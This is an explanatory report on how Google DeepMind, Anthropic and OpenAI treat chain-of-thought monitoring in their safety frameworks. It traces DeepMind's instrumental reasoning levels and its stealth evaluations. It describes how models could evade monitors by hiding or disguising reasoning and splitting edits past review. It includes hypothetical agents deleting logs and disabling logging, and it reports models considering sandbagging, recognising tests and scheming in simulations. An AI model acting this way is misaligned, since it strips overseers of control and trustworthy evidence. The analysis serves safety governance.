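# Chain-of-thought monitoring in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

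## What safety frameworks are and how reading a model's reasoning can serve as a safeguard

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of supervising an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. The reader, usually another AI model but sometimes a person, looks for harmful intentions or actions. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three leading AI developers, all publish measurements of how well this monitoring works on their models. They have also published policies on the safeguards a model needs as it grows more capable. Monitoring is an awkward fit for these policies because they are meant to hold for future models, while the readability of a model's reasoning depends on how developers happen to build and train models now.

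### Thresholds, evaluations and safety cases

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required or recommended safeguards. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve frameworks existed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

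A framework's core is a conditional promise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer promising to tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for new safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI has two tiers in each area of risk. A model at "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development.

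Developers run evaluations, which are tests for a dangerous ability, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because the developer won't apply the extra safeguards if a test underrates the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers usually evaluate the model first, then add safeguards, then judge the remaining risk. Some frameworks call for a safety case at that last step.

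A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's example, the objective is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

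A developer can argue that a weak model is safe simply because it is not able to do the harm in question. Once a model is able, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities in that way. Chain-of-thought monitoring could support either argument. It matters most for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, including by undermining human control. Safeguards against misuse can focus on the user, but guarding against misalignment requires watching the model itself.

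Safety frameworks were slow to cover misalignment. In the versions that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's listed it among the risks covered. Anthropic's and OpenAI's listed weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended covering weapons and cyberattacks in its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks, and reported no broad consensus on what else to include. Developers had therefore settled least on how to cover misalignment, the risk for which reading a model's reasoning is most useful.

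### What the monitor reads

To make a *reasoning* model, a developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. The model learns to write a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, explains why this working is useful for safety. The paper points out that in the plain form of this training, the reward depends only on the result. The chain of thought is therefore under less pressure to look good than the final answer is, and it may contain intentions that training teaches a model to keep out of its answers.

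They describe a monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought and other relevant information and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands as well as write text) to cut its storage bill. The agent lists the log folders, sets them to delete anything older than thirty days, and reports the saving. Each command is routine, but the chain of thought contains this: "The access log from early May shows that I copied the customer database. A thirty-day limit removes it before Monday's audit." The commands alone would give a monitor no reason to intervene, but if it also reads the reasoning, it can hold the deletion until a person has looked at the log.

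Tests show that monitors catch more when they can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR result in which access to the reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%, which still leaves one case in five uncaught. *Embedded Assessments* also notes that many monitors read transcripts only after the model has acted. In the storage example, such a monitor would raise the alarm after the log was gone.

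The faithfulness of a chain of thought is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's behaviour. It is easily confused with monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing or about to do. If the storage agent left out half of its reasons, its reasoning would be rather unfaithful, but the one sentence about the audit would still be enough for a monitor to catch it.

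### Why the reasoning might be readable

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, and they support very different amounts of trust.

The stronger reason is necessity, since on hard tasks the model may have to write its reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Inside the stack, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move back down. When a problem takes more consecutive steps than one pass through the stack allows, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in at the bottom layer. The chain of thought then works as memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division. Korbak and colleagues think many of the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, are likely to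 be hard in this sense because they require planning and avoiding detection.

They caution that although the model must put some of its reasoning in the text, people may not be able to understand it. A model could in principle give words private meanings, although its early training on human writing makes it tend to use language as people do. The text might also contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. They also caution that some grave harms may not require long reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where a single simple act could be enough.

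The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their intentions even when they don't need to. Researchers have found lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the reasoning of misbehaving models. A change in training, or a model's awareness that someone is reading, could end this habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

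The difference is crucial for a safety case. If a certain harm requires written reasoning, and the monitor can read that reasoning, then a clean chain of thought is evidence that the model is not planning that harm. If the model merely tends to reveal its plans, a suspicious chain of thought is still informative, but a clean one proves little. Korbak and colleagues warn of "a false sense of safety" in this situation. A developer whose safety case rests mainly on monitoring therefore has to show that the harm requires written reasoning. If monitoring is only an additional safeguard, it is enough to show that the model tends to reveal its plans.

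### What could end it

The 2025 paper lists several developments that could make reasoning unreadable, some of which could happen without anyone making a bad decision. More reinforcement learning, for example, might have this effect, because nothing keeps the reasoning in good English if reward depends only on results. Earlier experiments had already shown language models drifting away from good English. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents that included "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because outsiders would have struggled to understand the original.

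Grading the reasoning is another danger. A developer may reward a model for reasoning that is shorter, free of offensive content or free of bad intentions. The model can then learn to write reasoning that scores well while behaving as before. This pressure can also arise by accident. The same network often produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look better too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Even if engineers use a monitor only to find and close loopholes in training tasks, they may, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose reasoning does not trigger it.

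A new architecture would be a more fundamental change, because it would remove a model's need to reason in words. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in internal numbers and never turn the steps into words. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model that a developer has confirmed to work this way. Press reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moves partway toward this design. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI denies that the model's thinking happens in a hidden layer.

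More capable models may also be harder to monitor. A stronger model can do more within a single pass through its layers, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. It may also become better at disguising what it does write. Researchers measure part of this ability as controllability, which is how well a model can alter its chain of thought on request. High controllability makes monitoring less trustworthy because a model that can reshape its reasoning when a tester asks could also do so unasked if it had a motive. Davies and Bearman treat controllability as a likely precondition for deliberate concealment, but not as proof of it. They cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did more without written reasoning than its predecessors and controlled its reasoning better.

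Korbak and colleagues hesitate to recommend that developers promise unconditionally to keep reasoning readable. They think training a model to reason in safer ways might improve its behaviour enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability, and such a promise would rule that training out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability advises against training reasoning to "look nice" and favours architectures that need written reasoning, but it qualifies both recommendations with "All else equal". Developers therefore have a respectable reason to avoid a firm commitment, but also a self-interested one, because a less readable model may be cheaper or more capable.

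### How far a document binds its author

Developers write about chain-of-thought monitoring in four kinds of document, and the same sentence carries different weight in each.

A policy, meaning the framework proper, sets out what the developer says it will do. Most such commitments began as voluntary, and the developer can revise them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and "comply with" a framework. But the developer chooses the wording, and if it is vague, the duty to comply requires little.

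A policy can also have an exploratory section, in which the developer describes how it might handle a risk for which it has no settled method. This section sets out a direction of work, but readers can easily mistake it for a commitment because it appears in the same document as the developer's commitments, with the same signatories.

Research sketches show what a safety case might look like if certain techniques worked and certain evidence existed, but they are not binding on anyone. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built like their sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. A sketch published by a developer's employees is good evidence of how people inside the company think, but not of what the company will do.

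Reports and blog posts about practice cover what a developer has measured, done or noticed. They include system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* discloses that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This disclosure is more informative about the real state of monitoring than most policy language. The overview also calls preserving monitorability a core goal of OpenAI's research program, but OpenAI could miss that goal without breaking any rule.

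### Five questions about weight and fallback

The answers to five questions show how much a developer relies on reading the chain of thought and what its fallback is if this monitoring stops working.

1. What triggers monitoring? It may be a capability threshold, a type of use, or a general habit of the company. A developer who starts monitoring only at a threshold depends on the evaluations to notice that the model has crossed it.
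2. Does the developer require monitoring, promise it, or only suggest it? "We will" and "mitigations could include" can stand a few lines apart in the same policy.
3. What stands beside it? The Frontier Model Forum calls chain-of-thought monitoring one layer of defence among several. Other layers include checks on the model's actions, limits on its access, and activation monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the model's internal numerical states. Bengio and colleagues judge current methods of that last sort to be neither robust nor reliable, so it matters whether a developer names them as a present safeguard or as a hope.
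4. What test must monitoring pass? A single accuracy figure will not do, as Korbak and colleagues explain. A monitor with many false alarms can still serve where it costs little to have the model try again. A monitor with an excellent score can fail against a model that is trying to get past it, which is why they suggest having a "red team" attack the safeguards on purpose.
5. What happens if monitoring fails? The developer might withdraw the model, restrict it, return to an earlier and more readable version from the same training run, or bring in a different safeguard. It might also disclose the decline and release the model, as Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

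## Google DeepMind's two instrumental reasoning levels

Of the three developers, Google DeepMind came closest to making the failure of chain-of-thought monitoring a threshold in its framework. In February 2025 it defined two "instrumental reasoning" levels. A model at level 1 could undermine human control if nobody monitored it, and a model at level 2 could do so even when monitored. The company proposed a safeguard for level 1 but had none for level 2. It softened its language about the level 1 safeguard in September 2025 and dropped level 2 in April 2026, still without a safeguard for it.

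### Version 1.0: autonomy, but no misalignment

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the policy as preparation for risks beyond those posed by models at the time. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but had no section on misalignment.

The closest thing to one was the autonomy threshold. The critical Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* quotes its definition, which covers a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. A model could have this ability and use it only when a person asks, so the threshold did not address whether a model might turn against its developer. According to the news site DailyAI, Google DeepMind left protection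 against "systems acting adversarially against humans" to future work. It also conceded that a model might reach a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, a problem that later became more acute with level 2.

### How version 2.0 defined the levels

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February 2025. The company removed the autonomy domain and explained in a footnote that a new section on "deceptive alignment" covered most of the advanced risk in that domain. Google DeepMind used this term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, and took no position in the section on how likely this was.

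Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about means, such as working out which steps would bring about a goal. Any useful agent does a good deal of it. Google DeepMind was concerned with two abilities that it makes possible:

- *Situational awareness* is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. An agent shows some of it when it learns from a configuration file which of its commands go into a log, and then acts on that knowledge.
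- *Stealth* is the ability to get around basic oversight. An agent might split a forbidden change to a program into pieces so small that a reviewer approves each one.

A model reaches level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches level 2 when the company cannot detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including the scratchpads in which it reasons.

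These definitions set a low threshold, because a model reaches the level as soon as the company can no longer show that it can't undermine control, even if nobody has shown that it can. The definitions also concern only ability, so a model with no tendency to undermine control could reach level 2.

### Two safety cases, and a model that outgrows both

Google DeepMind expected developers to handle this risk with safety cases. Under version 2.0, the argument in a safety case should hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Developers should then test their safeguards in *control evaluations*, in which a red team attacks the safeguards to check that they do what the safety case claims.

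The approach relied on two safety cases. In what can be called the incapability case, the developer argues that the model is below the threshold and so could not substantially undermine control. In the monitoring case, the developer argues that an automated monitor would catch the model's malicious behaviour, and supports this with a control evaluation. When the developer can make neither argument, the model has reached level 2.

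Suppose a developer wants a model called Heron to maintain the software its staff use to train new models. The developer worries that Heron could switch off the logging of its own commands, so testers tell Heron to do that without anyone noticing.

At first, Heron fails to find out where the logs go, and ordinary code review catches its edits. The incapability case therefore holds, and on this argument the developer can let Heron work without reading its reasoning.

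After more training, Heron discovers that reviewers look closely only at changes of more than fifty lines. It splits the edit into nine small changes, and the logging stops. The incapability case has failed, so Heron is at level 1. The developer adds a monitor that reads Heron's chain of thought, and a red team has Heron try again with instructions to get past the monitor too. Heron still has to plan the order of its edits in writing, and the monitor flags the plan in nearly every run, early enough for a person to stop the changes. The monitoring case holds, and Heron stays at level 1.

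A year later, the developer repeats the exercise. Heron now describes the nine edits as routine tidying, or plans them without writing the plan down, and the monitor misses most of the attempts. Neither case is available, so Heron is at level 2.

Google DeepMind never said how often a monitor must succeed to pass a control evaluation. Success in nearly every run might be enough if the harm is a disabled log that staff can switch back on, but not if it is theft of the model.

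The example also shows that level 2 depends on the monitor as much as on the model. If the developer built a better monitor, Heron could drop back to level 1. If a change in training turned its reasoning into private shorthand, Heron could reach level 2 without becoming more cunning. The test was therefore useful as a warning that monitoring had failed, whatever the cause. But an unreadable chain of thought would not necessarily trigger that warning. The monitoring case called for an adequate "automated monitoring process", and a monitor that passed the control evaluation by reading only Heron's actions would have met that requirement.

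### What changed in version 3.0

Google DeepMind then released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025. It renamed the risk "misalignment" and kept both definitions, but changed much of the surrounding material.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring at level 1 | "an effective mitigation" | "one possible mitigation" |
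| Where the monitor would run | High-stakes deployments | High-stakes internal deployments |
| Status of the section | Exploratory | Exploratory and "illustrative only" |
| Standard for accepting the risk | A safety case that assumes a hostile model | None |
| Test for level 2 | Neither safety case holds | None beyond the definition |
| Response at level 2 | Future research | Future research |
| Pausing deployment or development | An option when safeguards fall short | Absent |

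The change from "effective" to "one possible" probably matters least, though it is the easiest to quote. The newer wording describes the evidence better, since Korbak and colleagues, some of them Google DeepMind researchers, warned that a clean chain of thought can prove little. The older wording also wasn't backed by a firm commitment to monitor. Elsewhere in version 2.0, Google DeepMind said only that it "may" apply automated monitoring to models at level 1.

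Losing the two safety cases did more damage. Under version 2.0, an outsider could have asked which of the two arguments Google DeepMind was making for a given model, and could have requested the control evaluation behind it. Version 3.0 contained nothing as specific to ask about. Google DeepMind set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for either level, meaning conditions under which it would judge the remaining risk tolerable. It also left misalignment off its formal list of risk domains, citing the section's exploratory nature. In December 2025, METR found coverage of misalignment only in Google DeepMind's framework, and that coverage was a section the company itself called an illustration.

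The option to pause disappeared too. Under version 2.0, if a model's risks were too great for the available safeguards, Google DeepMind's response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until it had adequate ones. This provision applied to every threshold in the framework, including the instrumental reasoning levels. It fitted level 2 exactly because that level is defined as the point at which the available safeguard no longer suffices.

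The corresponding passage of version 3.0 has no such sentence, and neither does version 3.1. Google DeepMind kept a check on deployment for misuse and machine-learning research. If a model reaches one of those thresholds, an internal governance body must approve its safety case before the model is deployed. This check does not stop further development, and in version 3.0 it did not apply to the instrumental reasoning levels. The company said it lacked risk acceptance criteria because its approach to misalignment was new and exploratory. It gave no reason for dropping the two safety cases or the option to pause.

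### The separate process for machine-learning research

The firm language in version 3.0 is in the section on machine-learning research, where Google DeepMind set two thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can fully do the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

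In version 2.0, Google DeepMind treated AI research abilities as a misuse risk, and its governance body reviewed a safety case only before general public release. Version 3.0 extended the review to large-scale internal deployments. This improved protection against misalignment, because a model that does AI research may do most of its work inside the company. Google DeepMind noted that such abilities may come with a greater ability to undermine human control, and that they give a developer a reason to deploy the model more widely.

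The company starts with a set of safeguards, which it tests with automated evaluations, red teaming and research into likely threats. It then writes a safety case, for which it may consider factors such as whether the model could get around the safeguards, how likely the model is to be misaligned, and evidence from past incidents. The governance body must find the case adequate before any external or large-scale internal deployment. After deployment, the company may revise the case in response to new evidence, and it sends material revisions back to the same body.

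Google DeepMind's examples of safeguards included limits on what the model is able to do, monitoring and escalation, auditing, alignment training, and measures against large-scale misuse. It did not mention the chain of thought. A monitor that read only the model's commands would count as monitoring here, and a safety case could rely mostly on something other than monitoring. The process could therefore withstand the loss of readable reasoning better than the misalignment section could, but it does not require the company to notice or report that loss.

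This process also could not replace a response at level 2, because a different ability triggers the process. Heron might learn to hide sabotage from its monitor long before it could replace a whole research team. During that period, version 3.0 required no safety case for Heron's misalignment risk.

### Is an unfilled threshold worth publishing?

By defining level 2, Google DeepMind said publicly that monitoring, its one proposed safeguard, had a limit, and roughly where. The company could easily have described only monitoring, and readers could then have assumed that it would keep working. Defining the limit gave researchers a problem to work on and critics a question to ask. It was also better than promising a technique that did not yet work, because people inside and outside the company might have relied on that promise.

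The objection is that a framework should consist of conditional promises, and Google DeepMind set a condition for level 2 but promised no new action if a model met it. Under "mitigation" it wrote that it was actively researching approaches, but it was already doing that research and would have continued whether or not any model reached level 2.

The objection is right about version 3.0 but only partly right about version 2.0. A developer that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still know what to do in the meantime. It could keep the model out of high-stakes work until some safeguard passes a control evaluation. Version 2.0 had most of the parts for such a rule. If neither safety case held for a model, there was no argument for deploying it, and the company had named a pause as an option. The company never combined these parts into a commitment, but a reader could infer the responsible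 course. Version 3.0 lacked both parts.

A strict rule might make a company shelve a harmless model, because "cannot rule out" is an easy condition to meet. And if Google DeepMind pauses while its rivals carry on, the world may not be much safer. In version 2.0, it argued that mitigating deceptive alignment requires safeguards on *all* AI systems with critical capabilities, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both points favour a narrow rule, perhaps one that covers only the riskiest internal uses, but they don't justify having no rule.

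### Version 3.1: level 1 survives under another name

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still the newest edition the company listed more than five months later. The company merged misalignment and machine-learning research into a single domain and stopped naming the instrumental reasoning levels.

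Level 1 is now the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". Its definition is almost unchanged, with "discover" replacing "work out", but its rank is different. Tracked levels are a new kind of threshold, set below the Critical Capability Levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm.

Google DeepMind attached more duties to the tracked level than it had to level 1 in version 3.0, despite the lower rank. Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after its safeguards. These assessments cover "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to automate AI research or to build internal security infrastructure. If the company finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without additional safeguards, it promises to apply them, and it gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. A governance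 body must also accept the remaining risk before any external or high-risk internal deployment. For misalignment, the company has changed "may" to "will", though the commitment depends on its own assessment. The change could have some legal force under California's Senate Bill 53.

However, the standard of proof has fallen. The tracked level does not require a safety case, which Google DeepMind now reserves for models at a Critical Capability Level. The company can accept the risk if it finds that its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would create a material risk of significant harm. In version 2.0, the safety case had to work even against a model that was trying to undermine control. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind could deploy Heron even if it beat its monitor in every test, provided the company was confident that it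 lacked those propensities. That confidence would be hard to justify. Heron is at the tracked level because it is good at working out its surroundings, so it might behave well in a test because it has recognised the test.

There is no instrumental reasoning level above Level 2. The thresholds above the tracked level concern how much AI research a model can accelerate or automate, not whether monitoring still works. If monitoring failed, the company would weigh the failure as one of several factors in its periodic assessment, under the effectiveness of safeguards and the chance that a model circumvents them. The governance body could refuse deployment on that ground, but the model would not have crossed any published threshold, and the framework specifies no replacement for the monitor.

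This leads to a smaller loss, in what Google DeepMind aims to report to governments. It aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It had a similar aim in the two earlier versions, and level 2 was an obvious candidate for such a report because it was a Critical Capability Level with no known mitigation. The aim does not cover tracked levels. The change log mentions that the two domains were merged but not that level 2 was removed.

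A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considers it an improvement overall and welcomes the tracked levels because they start risk management earlier. However, the reviewer calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and finds it unclear which evaluations would show that a model has reached it. The reviewer also criticizes the governance section for not specifying who can block a deployment. That omission matters more now than it would have in 2025, because the governance body's decision is the only fallback left in the framework.

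The vagueness already affects Gemini 4 Argon. In its safety report on the model, quoted in Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level without mitigations. The framework does not answer the old level 2 question, but a separate plan for securing the company's agents does. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, analysis of a model's behaviour and inspection of its internals would take over if its reasoning became opaque.

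## How Google DeepMind tests whether a model has passed those levels

Google DeepMind tests for level 1 by giving a model tasks that require stealth or situational awareness and counting how many it can do. It has assumed that a model below level 1 cannot have reached level 2, and has not published a separate test for level 2. Its 2025 models fell well short of level 1, but by September 2026 the company could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the tracked level that replaced level 1.

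### From a definition to a score

Google DeepMind calls these tests early warning evaluations. The company runs them before it first releases a new frontier model, and may run lighter tests when a later version of the model gains significant abilities. It also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each Critical Capability Level. A model that crosses this threshold may reach the level before the next round of testing, so the company examines it more closely and draws up a response plan.

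Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They began with three ways a model with hidden aims could do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people into bad decisions. Organisations already use code review and security monitoring to guard against employees who might try the same things, and these checks usually prevent serious sabotage. If they work about as well on AI systems, a model would need the stealth of the most capable people to get past them. It would also need basic situational awareness to choose a strategy that suits its surroundings.

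In each of the five stealth tests, the model receives an ordinary task and a forbidden one, and must complete the forbidden one unnoticed. In "Cover Your Tracks", it acts as a personal assistant that has to make the user miss an important meeting, knowing that the user may review a log of its actions. To do this, it has to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and remove the evidence from the log. People who tried the task always managed the first three steps and often remembered the fourth. The models of early 2025 read the email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never replied to it or removed the evidence. To pass a stealth test, a model has to do better than the top half of the people who attempted it.

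The eleven situational awareness tests measure whether a model can learn about its own setup and change it to complete a task, without anyone suggesting this. In "Max Tokens", a configuration file limits the agent to very short outputs, but its task requires a long one. The agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro fifty attempts at these tests and looks for consistent success. In its hacking tests, by contrast, a single success in dozens of attempts counts as a solution. Requiring consistency is sensible for stealth, because a saboteur who fails once may not get another chance. It is harder to defend for situational awareness, because a company may run an agent thousands of times a day. An agent that discovers how to change its own limits in only one run out of fifty could still do so many times a day, and its other runs may look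 ordinary.

### What a failed test proves

Google DeepMind calls the incapability case described in the previous section, when it is built on these tests, a "scheming inability" safety case. Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned aims. The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot do severe harm even if its aims are misaligned. Because only one ability has to be missing, the argument can still hold if a model does well on one set of tests. But once a model does well on situational awareness, the argument depends entirely on a handful of stealth tests.

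The comparison with human employees is a weak point. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan for securing its own AI agents that also borrows from defences against malicious staff. But Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety and alignment team, cautioned that "AI is systematically different from humans" (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). Agents can act much faster and at greater scale than a rogue employee. Code review that stops a human saboteur may not cope with an agent that submits a thousand changes in an afternoon, and the agent could then do harm even if it were less stealthy than the best humans.

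The argument also holds only if the model was trying to pass the tests it failed. A model might underperform on purpose to avoid being flagged as dangerous, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company looked for sandbagging with automated checks and by reading transcripts of the misalignment and AI research tests. It found none, but in some transcripts the model recognised that the setting was artificial. In an easier version of Max Tokens, for instance, Gemini wrote, "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints." In one of the stealth tests, it considered "sandbagging" by giving up its secret goal and finishing only the main tasks, then decided that the secret goal was too important.

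These checks work only if Google DeepMind can read the model's reasoning. If Gemini's reasoning became opaque, the company would lose both its monitor and much of its evidence that a failed test was a real failure. The incapability case therefore also depends on readable reasoning, even though it doesn't use a monitor.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0, a method for scrutinising safety cases, and developed counter-cases to the company's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report new concerns that "materially affect the scope of the safety case". A narrower scope limits the settings in which a developer can use the argument, though it does not make Gemini 2.5 Pro dangerous. Google DeepMind's researchers had said that the case would need reassessment as models improved and as companies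 deployed them under different oversight.

### Results up to Gemini 4 Argon

Phuong and colleagues tested frontier models available in May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests. Every model failed the same six situational awareness tests. The models often did not identify what was limiting them, or did not try to change their setup.

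In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, though it had run the tests on a similar, earlier version of the model. (The report mentions five stealth tests in one passage but gives results for four.) The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached level 1, and that it therefore could not have reached level 2, because that threshold is "strictly higher". The inference is valid, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would have worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

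The low scores mattered because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Another group of testers found Gemini 3 Pro better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

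Three months later, the part of the argument based on situational awareness had weakened. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model, in Deep Think mode, succeeded almost every time on Max Tokens and on two other situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the remaining situational awareness tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so the company placed it below the alert threshold and below both levels. Neither the card nor the earlier Gemini 3 Pro report specifies how many tests a model must solve to cross that threshold.

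The threshold is meant to give Google DeepMind time before a model reaches the level. If a model is below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the level. The Argon report, which came about seven months after the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, ended a run of clear negative results. Its wording, as quoted by the commentator thezvi, is "cannot rule out" approaching the tracked level, which is a weaker statement than having reached it.

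It no longer makes sense to ask whether Argon crossed an alert threshold for this risk, because version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework defines alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels, and the successor to level 1 is a tracked level. The company still uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but it has not defined how close a model must get before a response plan is required.

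Thezvi found the Argon report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also noted that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that evidence conflicts on how much this affects its behaviour. In one case Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason would no longer apply if Argon believed nobody was watching.

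Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The available evidence makes that difficult to claim for the Gemini 3 models. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated tool that places models in simulated settings and looks for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the tool tried to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Because the situations were artificial, these rates can't be used to predict how often a model would misbehave in real work, but even 2% is too high to dismiss if an agent performs many thousands of tasks.

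### When a model needs written reasoning

If a model is too capable for the incapability case, the developer needs evidence that a monitor would catch the model if it misbehaved. Google DeepMind's main study of this question is *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) by Emmons and colleagues. Their case for monitoring first requires that a model need its chain of thought to work out how to achieve a difficult harmful goal without getting caught. A reader must then be able to tell from that reasoning that the model is doing something bad. Finally, an automated monitor must do this at scale about as well as a human auditor.

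Chain-of-thought monitoring can work even if the written reasoning is not faithful, but the task must be hard enough that the model needs to reason in writing. A model asked to choose between two job applicants might decide without written reasoning and then write a respectable justification that doesn't reveal a bias.

Emmons and colleagues revisited earlier experiments in which models had hidden the real reasons for their answers, but made the bad behaviour difficult enough that the models had to work through it in writing, where a monitor could see it. The researchers also tested whether models could deceive a monitor while completing tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning. Models sometimes succeeded, even on advanced chemistry problems, but only with substantial help from the researchers. Without that help, the models of 2025 seemed unlikely to evade a strong monitor.

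The finding supports relying on the level 1 monitor only for harms that the model cannot carry out without written reasoning. A developer therefore has to know which harms those are.

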